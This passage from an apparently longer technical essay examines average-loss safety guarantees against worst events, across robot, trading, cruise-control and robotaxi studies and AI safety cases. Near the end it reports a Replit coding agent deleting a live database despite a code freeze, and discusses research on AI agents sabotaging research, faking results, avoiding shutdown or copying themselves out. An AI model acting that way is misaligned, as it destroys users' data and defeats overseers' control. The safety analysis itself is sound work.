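A simulation can show both whether a controller meets its average target and how bad the worst moment of the same run was. Lekeufack and colleagues published both results for their robot-navigation test, so it offers the clearest comparison.

### A robot among recorded pedestrians

A simulated robot had to cross a scene from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The scene was one crowded video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of aerial recordings of pedestrians. The conformal controller's target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. The other methods tested were two planners with fixed settings and a method that uses adaptive conformal inference to build prediction sets around the pedestrians and plans a path around those sets.

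| Planner | Step size | Average distance | Closest approach | Collision | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | – | 4.06 m | 0.16 m | Yes | 8.6 s |
| Prediction sets | 0 | 5.20 m | 0.08 m | Yes | 27.2 s |
| Prediction sets | 0.01 | 4.58 m | 0.80 m | Yes | 26.7 s |
| Prediction sets | 0.1 | 4.77 m | 0.79 m | Yes | 24.7 s |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 3.30 m | 0.61 m | Yes | 20.0 s |
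| Conformal controller | 100 | 3.79 m | 1.14 m | No | 17.4 s |
| Conformal controller | 500 | 3.99 m | 1.12 m | No | 17.3 s |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 3.60 m | 1.27 m | No | 16.2 s |
| Very cautious | – | 6.29 m | 2.27 m | No | Never arrived |

All nine runs met the 2-metre target for average distance, even the one in which the robot ignored people, so meeting it doesn't distinguish the five runs with a collision from the four without. Among the runs that reached the goal, the one with the highest average distance also had the closest approach, at 8 centimetres, because time in open space more than offset the collision.

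At a step size of 50, the controller's average was 3.30 metres, well above the target, but the robot came within 0.61 metres of someone and spent 5% of the run closer than 0.87 metres. Lekeufack and colleagues explain that with a small step size the robot adapts too slowly to people nearby. Their theorem holds for any positive step size and doesn't rule out 50, so they found the problem by running the simulation. With the larger step sizes, the robot avoided collisions and reached its goal sooner, but every run used the same video and the same route, so this is weak evidence about other crowds.

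The prediction-set method had a collision in all three runs, although its target error rate was only 1%. Sometimes the sets grew too slowly for the robot to swerve in time. At other times they grew so large that they left no path, and pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. The test setup partly explains the second kind of collision, because the pedestrians came from a recording and could not step around the robot.

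Collision rates also need not change in proportion to the rates of milder violations. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) reports that its online method had a safety-violation rate of 53.2% and a collision rate of 3.0% with several agents in the scene. In a head-on meeting with one person, who passed on the left or right at random, the violation rate was 15.0% and the collision rate was 2.0%.

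### Dropped items and simulated shares

In the conveyor-belt test, the target was a failure rate of 5% among the items a robot arm tries to grasp. Lekeufack and colleagues ran the test 1,000 times for 2,000 rounds each. The controller stayed within the target and did as well as a rule that was given the right belt speed from the start. Two standard learning algorithms, one maximizing successful grasps and the other minimizing failures, exceeded the target.

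They do not report the worst round, but it can be estimated from the set-up. At the speed where 5% of grasps fail, the arm attempts about five items per round on average. In roughly four of the 2,000 rounds, it will drop everything it tries to pick up, which is the largest possible loss. The arm usually attempts only one item in those rounds, so the worst event here is harmless.

The trading simulation consists of 100 runs, each covering five years of hourly decisions. The investor's limit of 25% per year applies to the sum of all losing hours, without subtracting the winning ones. By that measure, a program that traded every hour would lose about 335% per year even if it broke even overall, so the limit is much stricter than a 25% limit on net losses. The controller met the limit whether the forecast was slightly useful or slightly misleading. A greedy strategy that traded on every forecast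 exceeded it. The prediction-set method stayed far below the limit and missed profits when the forecasts were good.

Here too, the published results give the cumulative loss but not the largest hourly loss. Simulated returns follow a normal distribution, so a program that traded in all 882,000 simulated hours would have a worst hourly loss of only a little over 2%, too small for clipping to affect it. The test supports the claim about the average, but the simulated market never crashed, so the test contains no event that could ruin the investor.

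### Tail targets on toxic text and share prices

Chen and colleagues tested their online CVaR controller on answers from Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model. As in their earlier toxicity tests, a standard classifier stood in for the human raters, and a biased version of it filtered the answers. This time, the controller adjusted the cut-off as it ran. The target for CVaR at β = 0.85 was 0.1.

The simulations used three streams of prompts and answers. The first stayed the same, the second shifted gradually towards the most toxic answers available, and the third shifted towards them in sudden jumps. Realized CVaR settled near 0.1 in all three, with larger swings in the second and third. A fixed cut-off, chosen from the first 1,000 samples, kept CVaR well below the target by discarding far more answers than necessary.

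The reported results do not include the toxicity of the most toxic answer that got through. A CVaR of 0.1 at this level allows 15 answers with the maximum toxicity of 1 in every 1,000 rounds, provided the others are harmless. The results also exclude the first 100 rounds, which were probably among the worst, because realized CVaR started above the target and then fell. Excluding them is reasonable for judging long-run behaviour, but a system that one bad round can destroy has to survive them too.

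Their second test divides money between the S&P 500 share index and ten-year US Treasury bonds, using market data from 1991 to 2025. The target is an average loss of 1% over the worst 15% of days. Measured over rolling 180-day windows, the average loss on those days stayed close to 1% for most of the period and rose modestly around the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the market turbulence after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

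The worst 15% of a 180-day window is 27 days. If one of those days brought a loss of 12% instead of 1%, the rolling figure would rise from 1% to about 1.4%. Over the whole 35 years, the tail contains about 1,300 days, so the same loss would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall figure. A "modest" rise in the curve can therefore come from one very large daily loss, and the results do not include the largest daily loss.

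In real data, the allowance from quiet periods raised the share of money in stocks, which peaked in calm periods, including those just before the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, and dropped afterwards. The controller therefore entered each crisis with a large holding of stocks, though it limited the damage from the later days.

### Fewer violations or milder ones

Weighting errors by severity should help with this kind of event. Wu and colleagues tested their weighted update on four control problems. The objective in each rewarded the system for leaving its permitted region, so violations were frequent enough to count. The table gives results over 10,000 steps of MountainCar, a standard problem in which a small car moves through a valley. A cost of 1 is the worst possible violation.

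| Target α | Update rule | Violations | Average cost per step | Average cost per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ordinary | 2,337 | 0.0208 | 0.089 |
| 0.5 | Weighted | 485 | 0.0041 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 598 | 0.0038 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | Weighted | 153 | 0.0008 | 0.052 |
| 0.01 | Ordinary | 89 | 0.0002 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | Weighted | 30 | 0.0001 | 0.023 |

The last column is the unrounded cost per step divided by the violation rate. Weighting removed between two thirds and four fifths of the violations, but the remaining ones were only 5% to 18% milder across all six targets in the study, so the gain on MountainCar came mostly from fewer violations. On a pendulum problem, the weighted rule reduced severity more, and in one setting the average violation was about 40% milder.

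Wu and colleagues do not report the largest violation, but their averages put an upper bound on it. With a target of 0.01, the weighted rule's total cost over the run was about 0.7, so no violation can have reached the maximum of 1. With a target of 0.1, the total was 7.9, so as many as seven violations could have reached the maximum.

The theory caps the average cost at α divided by the weight (100 here). The measured cost was between 70% and 82% of that cap at every target, so the controller uses most of the cost the operator allows, as the threshold cycle would suggest.

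In a short excerpt from another problem, an oscillator whose behaviour changes over time, the system initially left the permitted region under both rules. It returned after one violation under the weighted rule and after ten under the ordinary rule.

### What learned filters did at their worst moments

Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi, their filter with an adaptive threshold, on a simulated car that uses camera images to find goals among obstacles. They ran each controller 25 times for 1,000 steps. The lowest safety value in the table is the minimum from each run, averaged over the 25 runs. A negative value means the network predicts that failure is unavoidable.

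| Controller | Unsafe steps per run | Lowest safety value | Goals per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | −0.294 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | −0.107 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54 | −0.090 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | −0.060 | 0.80 |

The strictest version of ACoFi had 86% fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold, but its lowest value, which reflects the worst moment in a run, was only 44% closer to zero. That value is an average over runs, so the worst single run must have been at least as bad as the table suggests.

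The learned value function determines which steps count as "unsafe". The filter relies on the same network, so an error in it can affect both the car's behaviour and its score. Huriot and colleagues do not report how often the car hit something.

In a simpler test, a car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. Without disturbances, ACoFi had no unsafe steps in 16 runs. When random disturbances affected speed and steering, it averaged 2.4 unsafe steps in about 600, compared with 3.4 for the fixed threshold. The success rate was not evidence of safety, because every car reached its goal all five times, including the unfiltered one, which averaged 18 unsafe steps per run.

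### A cruise-control filter with no safe action left

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of a filter's failures in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*. They studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. Their filter checks each command against up to eight models of the vehicle, with different assumptions about its mass, the slope of the road and the strength of its motor. It adds a margin based on past prediction errors. If no command passes, or the solver fails to find one, the car brakes as hard as its controls allow.

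Each run lasts up to 50 seconds, during which the car ahead brakes and speeds up again. A run counts as safe if the gap never falls below 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. At 15 m/s, that is 25.5 metres.

| Controller | Safe runs out of 2,400 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,001 | 904 |
| Barrier-function filter, one model | 1,785 | 0 |
| Calibrated filter, fixed margin | 2,133 | 0 |
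| Calibrated filter, adaptive margin | 2,262 | 0 |
| Barrier-function filter, eight models | 2,375 | 0 |

Every filter prevented all collisions, which is strong evidence for having some hard layer. It is weaker evidence for adaptation, because the filter with the best record uses no calibrated margin and instead guards against all eight models. In a separate test of 180 runs, a fixed margin chosen on development data kept 162 runs safe and the adaptive filter kept 158 safe, a difference that could be due to chance.

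Zhou and colleagues also recorded why the filter fell back on braking. They tested a version whose checks match the assumptions of their theory more closely, over 180 runs with 90,000 steps in total. It fell back on braking 1,224 times, 812 times because no admissible action existed and 412 times because the solver failed. In 439 of the 812 steps without an admissible action, the gap was also too small. No collisions occurred in any of these 1,224 steps. The adaptive version fell back 1,241 times. No admissible action existed in 808 of those steps, and the gap was also too small in 276 of the 808.

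Fallbacks occurred in 1.4% of the steps, but 140 of the 180 runs had at least one. A proof that requires an admissible action at every step would therefore not cover most of these runs, even though the braking avoided a crash.

The gap between single steps and whole runs is even larger for prediction errors. In one set of tests, the calibrated error limit held for 97% of independent single steps, against a target of 90%, but it did not hold from beginning to end in any of 120 full runs. The single steps came from random driving, while the full runs included hard braking by the car ahead. The prediction model assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, so when that car brakes at 4 m/s², the error rises to about 0.40, more than four times the limit of 0.092.

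The timing supports this explanation. The car ahead starts to brake after 8 seconds in one scenario and after 10 in the other. At 10 seconds, 47.5% of runs had stayed within the limit throughout, and by 25 seconds none had. More random driving data would not have solved this problem. Zhou and colleagues later solved it by giving the model three possible accelerations for the car ahead, including the braking that occurs in the test. The largest error fell to 0.0035, and all 120 runs stayed within the limit.

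### What happens after a crash

A simulation's ability to measure catastrophe depends on what it does afterward. The table compares what each study's simulation does after a catastrophe and how the study reports the worst event.

| Test | After a severe event | Worst event reported | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot among pedestrians (Lekeufack and colleagues) | Run continues | Closest approach | One per setting |
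| Share trading (Lekeufack and colleagues) | Run continues | None | 100 |
| Toxic answers (Chen and colleagues) | Run continues | None | Three kinds of stream |
| Shares and bonds (Chen and colleagues) | History continues | None | One market history |
| Severity weighting (Wu and colleagues) | Run continues | None | Ten, but one for the MountainCar table |
| Learned filter (Huriot and colleagues) | Run continues | Average of each run's lowest value | 16 and 25 |
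| Cruise control (Zhou and colleagues) | Collision ends the run | Number of collisions | 2,400 per controller |

Only the cruise-control study treats a collision as the end of a run. In the pedestrian test, the robot that collided at a step size of 50 continued and counts as having reached its goal. In the simpler test of the learned filter, the simulator moved the car back to a starting position when the car hit a wall, but not when it hit an obstacle. Continuing a run is sensible after a violation from which the system can recover, but after anything worse, later good steps improve the average of a run that should have ended.

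Ending a run at a collision can also distort comparisons of comfort. The unfiltered cruise controller had by far the smoothest ride, partly because 904 of its runs ended in a collision and contributed no further data. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn against comparing comfort across methods. They avoid the problem in their safety figures by counting every such run as unsafe.

### How many runs a rare event needs

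Even if no collision occurs in a number of independent runs, the true chance of a collision per run may be well above zero. The table gives the highest chance that remains plausible at 95% confidence.

| Runs without a collision | Upper limit on the chance per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 2,400 | 0.12% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

The cruise-control study comes closest to a useful upper limit on the failure rate, but its 2,400 runs per filter are not independent, because all 12 driving policies face the same 200 starting situations. If the policies fail in the same situations, the runs provide little more evidence than 200 independent runs would, and a limit of 1.5% is more cautious than one of 0.12%. Most of the other studies have at most a hundred runs per setting, which is too few to support a claim about events rarer than about one in 30 runs.

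Comparing two controllers takes even more runs. Suppose one has a collision in 0.1% of runs and the other in 0.05%. A tester would need about 47,000 independent runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Even three million runs would cover only the hazards in the simulator. In the main cruise-control comparison, the car ahead never brakes harder than 4 m/s², and the filter gets the exact gap and speeds from the simulator instead of estimating them with sensors. The runs would therefore include no emergency stops at 8 m/s² and no faulty radar readings.

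## What operating records can show about rare severe events

Vehicles on real roads make emergency stops and get faulty radar readings, so a company can learn things from its operating record that no simulator would have shown. But the record usually contains few deaths or none, and many different death rates could have produced that result, so the company can't use it to estimate precisely how often its driving system will kill somebody.

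### The rule of three

Suppose the delivery robot works 365 shifts without injuring anyone. If each shift independently has a chance p of an injury, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^365. This is 5% at p = 0.82% and lower for any higher p, so 0.82% is the 95% upper limit on the chance of an injury per shift. For n clean trials the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limits given earlier for collision-free simulation runs come from the same calculation.

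If p is 0.82%, the chance of another 365 clean shifts is again only 5%. A full year without an injury therefore cannot rule out a 95% chance of an injury in the following year. This is the worst case consistent with the record. A forecast that starts with every value of p equally likely puts the chance of a second clean year at about one half.

The calculation also requires p to stay the same, but a conformal controller changes p as it adjusts λ. In the threshold cycle, the robot had 301 harmless rounds before its first collision. Each of them raised λ, which made a collision in round 302 certain. After round 301, the rule of three would have put the chance of that collision at no more than about 1%.

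### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive before testing could show they are as safe as human drivers. At the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rule of three implies that they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. At the time, no developer had logged much more than 1.3 million miles. Counting fatal crashes instead of deaths gives 291 million miles, according to Driverless Future, a blog about self-driving cars.

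Each death in the record raises the requirement. The table gives the distance after which the 95% upper limit falls to the human rate.

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A car twice as safe as a human driver would probably fail this test, because its chance of covering 275 million miles without a death is only about 22%. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the necessary distance ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what a developer wants to show. They concluded that test drives alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

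Other industries have set even stricter targets, such as a failure probability below one in a billion per hour for some safety-critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a machine meets this target would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand identical machines would still need 342 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement prompted their best-known paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), which argued that testing cannot establish reliability this extreme. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also accepts that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

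All these figures concern how often failures happen. A clean record puts no limit on the damage from a failure that has not happened yet. The Bahadur–Savage theorem rests on the same reasoning, since a value rare enough to be missing from a sample can be large enough to change the mean by any amount.

### The robotaxi record

Robotaxis have since driven the distance that seemed out of reach in 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences, percentages and totals it publishes.

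| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The reductions are far too large to be due to chance. Even in the last row, three observed crashes give a 95% upper limit of 7.75 expected crashes, less than one seventh of the human figure.

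Bias is a bigger worry than chance, because Waymo analyses its own record and companies report crashes differently from private drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, estimates that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police, and Waymo raises the human figure for injuries to account for this. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its own cars. The comparison also depends on whether a rate counts crashes or crashed cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is half a crash per 100 miles but one crashed car per 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's record normally counts crashed cars, so Waymo calculates the human rate in the same way.

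Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road-safety organization, made their own comparison and also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Before comparing, they removed hundreds of redundant crash reports, along with incidents in which the automation was not engaged.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. The probability of seeing none would be about 5.2%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. This comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

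Waymo vehicles have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light in San Francisco and killed a passenger in one of them. An empty Waymo was among the six vehicles struck, though Shaban, reporting for NBC Bay Area, said that nobody was blaming it. In August 2026, after the period in the table, a man in Dallas died when another car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's crash figures include collisions regardless of fault. That is sensible for hundreds of injury crashes, since the human figures also include crashes the driver didn't cause. But with only one or two deaths, including or excluding a single case can change the required distance by more than 100 million miles.

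The record also pools miles from every software version the fleet has used. Waymo does this because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and recent versions account for most of the distance. But a new release could contain a fault that no earlier version had, and the old miles would be evidence against that fault only if the company could show that the relevant behaviour had not changed.

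### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, also had good averages. Over its first million driverless miles, Cruise reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment, and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. Compared with ride-hailing drivers in the city, the reductions were 65% and 74%, according to Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023).

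On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement between the regulator and the company, the Cruise car braked but could not avoid hitting her, and she fell underneath it. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* adds that the car had failed to detect her underneath it and was pulling over to the side of the road.

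Pulling over is a common fallback after a collision, but here it caused further harm. A collision count would not show this harm, because the crash would add one to the total whether or not the car moved afterward. All the cars in a fleet may share such a fault, so a million miles in which nobody was trapped under a car provide no evidence about it. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars a month later to update their software.

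Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the whole incident on 3 October, but the written report it filed later that day left out the dragging, as did its follow-up report on 11 October. No written report mentioned it until 3 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among its grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise denied that it had withheld footage of the dragging from the DMV and said it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023).

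The federal reports are no longer in dispute. Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a separate criminal case, in which Cruise admitted filing a false record and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement.

Cruise's fleet may well have had fewer collisions than human drivers, as its averages indicated, and still have been unfit to operate without changes. But the false report weakened the averages as evidence, because a regulator who relies on a company's crash record has to trust the company's account of each crash.

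### Incidents without a denominator

Calculating a rate requires counts of both events and opportunities for them, and incident reports supply only the first. A background paper from the California State Assembly states that companies with autonomous vehicles reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in 12 months. That count alone doesn't show whether the cars are safe. The same paper gives 61.5 million miles for Waymo in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but dividing the crashes by these miles would mix different companies, places and periods. Crashes also differ in severity. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reported, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph (excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists).

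Incidents can still reveal a hazard that the rates leave out. In April 2026, Waymo's safety committee began reviewing six cases in which its cars had failed to respond properly to freeway closures. The company then recalled all 3,871 robotaxis with its fifth-generation driving system because they might enter construction zones at speed. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into Closed Highway Construction Lanes*, the cars may do this because they fail to recognize the zone or because they give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

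Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the problem recurred when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that California barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo pointed out that there had been no collisions or injuries there, so an average of crash losses would have recorded zeros. Waymo's published comparison would not have helped either, because it covers only surface streets. The regulator acted on a repeated near miss, without waiting for enough deaths to calculate a rate.

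### AI agents that destroy data

Software agents raise the same problem. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. The user, entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, reported that the agent's messages described the data as unrecoverable, but he restored it. The deletion was a serious failure but not a catastrophe in the sense used here, because a backup made it reversible.

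One such incident shows that an agent can ignore an explicit instruction and delete live data. Estimating the probability of this per task would also require knowing how many times similar agents had the same access and did not delete any.

A developer can measure how often an agent takes destructive actions by testing it on tasks that invite them. Suppose an agent avoids destructive actions in 980 of 1,000 test tasks, a score of 98%. The score would be the same whether the 20 failures deleted temporary files or customer records. It would also be the same whether the failures were spread evenly or all came from one kind of task, such as cleaning up a full disk. In the latter case, a customer who uses the agent mainly for that task would face a much higher risk than 2%. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone could have restored the data, which depends partly on the customer's backups.

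If the test tasks resembled ordinary work, a 2% failure rate would mean about 20,000 destructive actions in a million tasks. Even if the agent took no destructive actions in 1,000 test tasks, there could still be up to 3,000 in a million. The true number could be much lower, because test designers choose situations likely to lead to destructive actions. It could also be higher if customers give the agent powers it did not have in the test.

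### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A developer can do better than the rule of three by measuring how close each test case came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that produced a refusal once may produce dangerous instructions in one answer out of 10,000. They call the chance of a dangerous answer the prompt's elicitation probability, and estimate it by generating many answers to the same prompt or, with less compute, by calculating the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

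The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score there back into a probability.

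On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The factor is one half in this invented example.

| The riskiest prompt in | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

With one answer per prompt, a test of 1,000 prompts would have about a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. Over 100,000 prompts, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be roughly one in three. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk and compute it with the formula for total catastrophe probability, using elicitation probabilities as the hazards.

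They tested the method on models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families, with prompts that asked for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts of the aggregate risk that used 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

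Another experiment varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above one half. A developer most needs a forecast in those cases, because the test itself has shown no failure.

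The extrapolation depends on the shape of the tail. Extreme-value theory allows three kinds of tail, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel kind, which produces the straight line. They acknowledge that a line through ten points is sensitive to the choice of test prompts, and that the test may be too small to reach the extreme tail. Pasche and colleagues' extrapolation of river floods has the same weakness. If the worst prompts after release work by a trick that none of the test prompts used, their risk may be far from the line.

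The method also assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption fails, though they note that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. Their experiments extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires six. They expect the line to extend that far, though nobody can check this before release.

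They suggest updating the forecast while the model is in use, which would reduce both problems. The developer would keep measuring the highest elicitation probability among recent prompts and intervene if it rose too far. This measure can rise before the first harmful answer appears, while a conformal controller that tracks only whether answers were harmful can't respond until after it.

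## What an average bound can support in a safety argument

A developer with a theorem, some simulations and an operating record still has to argue that the system is safe enough to use. Engineers call this argument a safety case. It includes a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, evidence for the claim, and the reasoning that connects them. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds.

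Suppose the delivery robot's operator claims that the robot is acceptably safe on the pavements of one town for one year. The evidence is the conformal controller's theorem and a log in which the average loss stays below the target. The weak point is the step from this evidence to the claim, because a low average loss implies acceptable safety only if several other claims are also true.

| Claim the operator must add | Possible evidence | What can happen if it is false |
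|---|---|---|
| No decision does more harm than the loss cap represents | Physical limits on speed, or limits on spending and access | A death counts the same as a bruise |
| People can repair the harm from an error | Timed trials of repairs, such as restoring a backup | The average recovers but the harm remains |
| The operator sees losses in time to act | Measured delays between errors and reports | Errors pile up before the first correction |
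| The system makes no more than a stated number of decisions | A workload limit that the operator enforces | A hundred copies do a hundred times the harm |
| A separate safeguard prevents catastrophic actions | A hard constraint and an analysis of how it can fail | One disaster disappears among millions of harmless rounds |

The theorem doesn't prove any of these claims. The loss cap it assumes applies only to the recorded loss. If the first two claims held for every action the robot could take, there would be no catastrophic actions and the last claim would be unnecessary. In practice, the first two hold for most actions, and the operator needs a separate argument for the rest.

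### When the stakes are low

*Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes a setting in which only the average matters. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. When an AI system starts to behave badly, its developers retrain it on new data, and its behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens. Retraining also adapts the system to changes in its surroundings. The system may do poorly for a while after a change, but the total loss while it adapts is small because each decision matters so little.

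In the formal definition, ρ is the most value that a single decision can destroy, and the latency, k, is the number of decisions made before the developers can retrain the system on what happened. The goal is for the system's total value over T decisions to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times ρk√T, where an aligned system is one that does what people want. With a constant of 1, ρ = 1 and k = 100, the permitted shortfall is 100,000 after a million decisions and a million after 100 million decisions. The permitted average shortfall per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

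The definition of ρ takes irreversibility into account. Christiano values a decision by how well things would go if the system made it and then behaved perfectly ever after. If the robot breaks a parcel, perfect behaviour afterwards preserves everything except the parcel, but if it sinks in a canal, even perfect behaviour cannot recover the deliveries it would have made. The conformal controller could record a loss of 1 for either event, but ρ must be at least as large as the entire loss from the sinking. Christiano says the bound is meaningful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

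With losses defined this way, the damage from each decision adds up exactly to the total loss. Suppose a delivery business would be worth 1,000 if every decision were right. A bad first decision lowers the best achievable value to 998, a good second decision leaves it there, and a bad third decision lowers it to 997. The drops of 2 and 1 add up to the total loss of 3. A training method that keeps this sum small therefore keeps the total loss small, even though the decisions affect one another.

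Stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model by many small corrections, provably does this when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped). The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, but Christiano expects similar behaviour from them if training can find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one. The argument also starts from a perfect objective, which would require the developers to know how much value each decision destroys. Christiano acknowledges that they cannot know this, since some effects take years to appear, and settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation.

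One could object that the low-stakes assumption removes the main danger, abrupt and irreversible actions by an AI system. Christiano replies that small decisions can also add up to a disaster. Even if safeguards made every large change take thousands of days, an AI system could make things worse through many small steps that people did not understand. This is a good reason to study the low-stakes case, but it also shows that small stakes per decision are not enough to make a system safe. People also have to recognize the losses, because a controller cannot respond to harm that its operator records as zero.

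Christiano splits the problem of aligning powerful AI systems roughly into low stakes and catastrophes, and starts with low stakes because it is easier to define. He does not claim that these systems are low-stakes. An average bound can therefore support the low-stakes part of a safety case once someone has shown that the setting is low-stakes.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, apply this idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They worry that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. In their plan, the agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, and does work that would take a person one to two weeks. It sends back a document like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

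The agent is slightly better than people at this work, so people cannot easily judge its answers. The developers therefore train it through debate. One AI system breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that imitates human judges decides the small questions at the end, and the result determines the systems' rewards. The developers hope that honesty is the winning strategy.

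The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game close to as well as possible.
2. Systems that play this well make mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share of mistakes at or below a limit, ε.
4. At this error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second and third claims give the average bound, and the fourth turns it into a statement about safety. To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues use Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and ε is 0.001, so that about ten actions are bad. If producing a false paper that passes every check takes 50 bad actions, ten are far too few. But the same error rate would be far too high if a single command could copy the agent to an outside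 computer.

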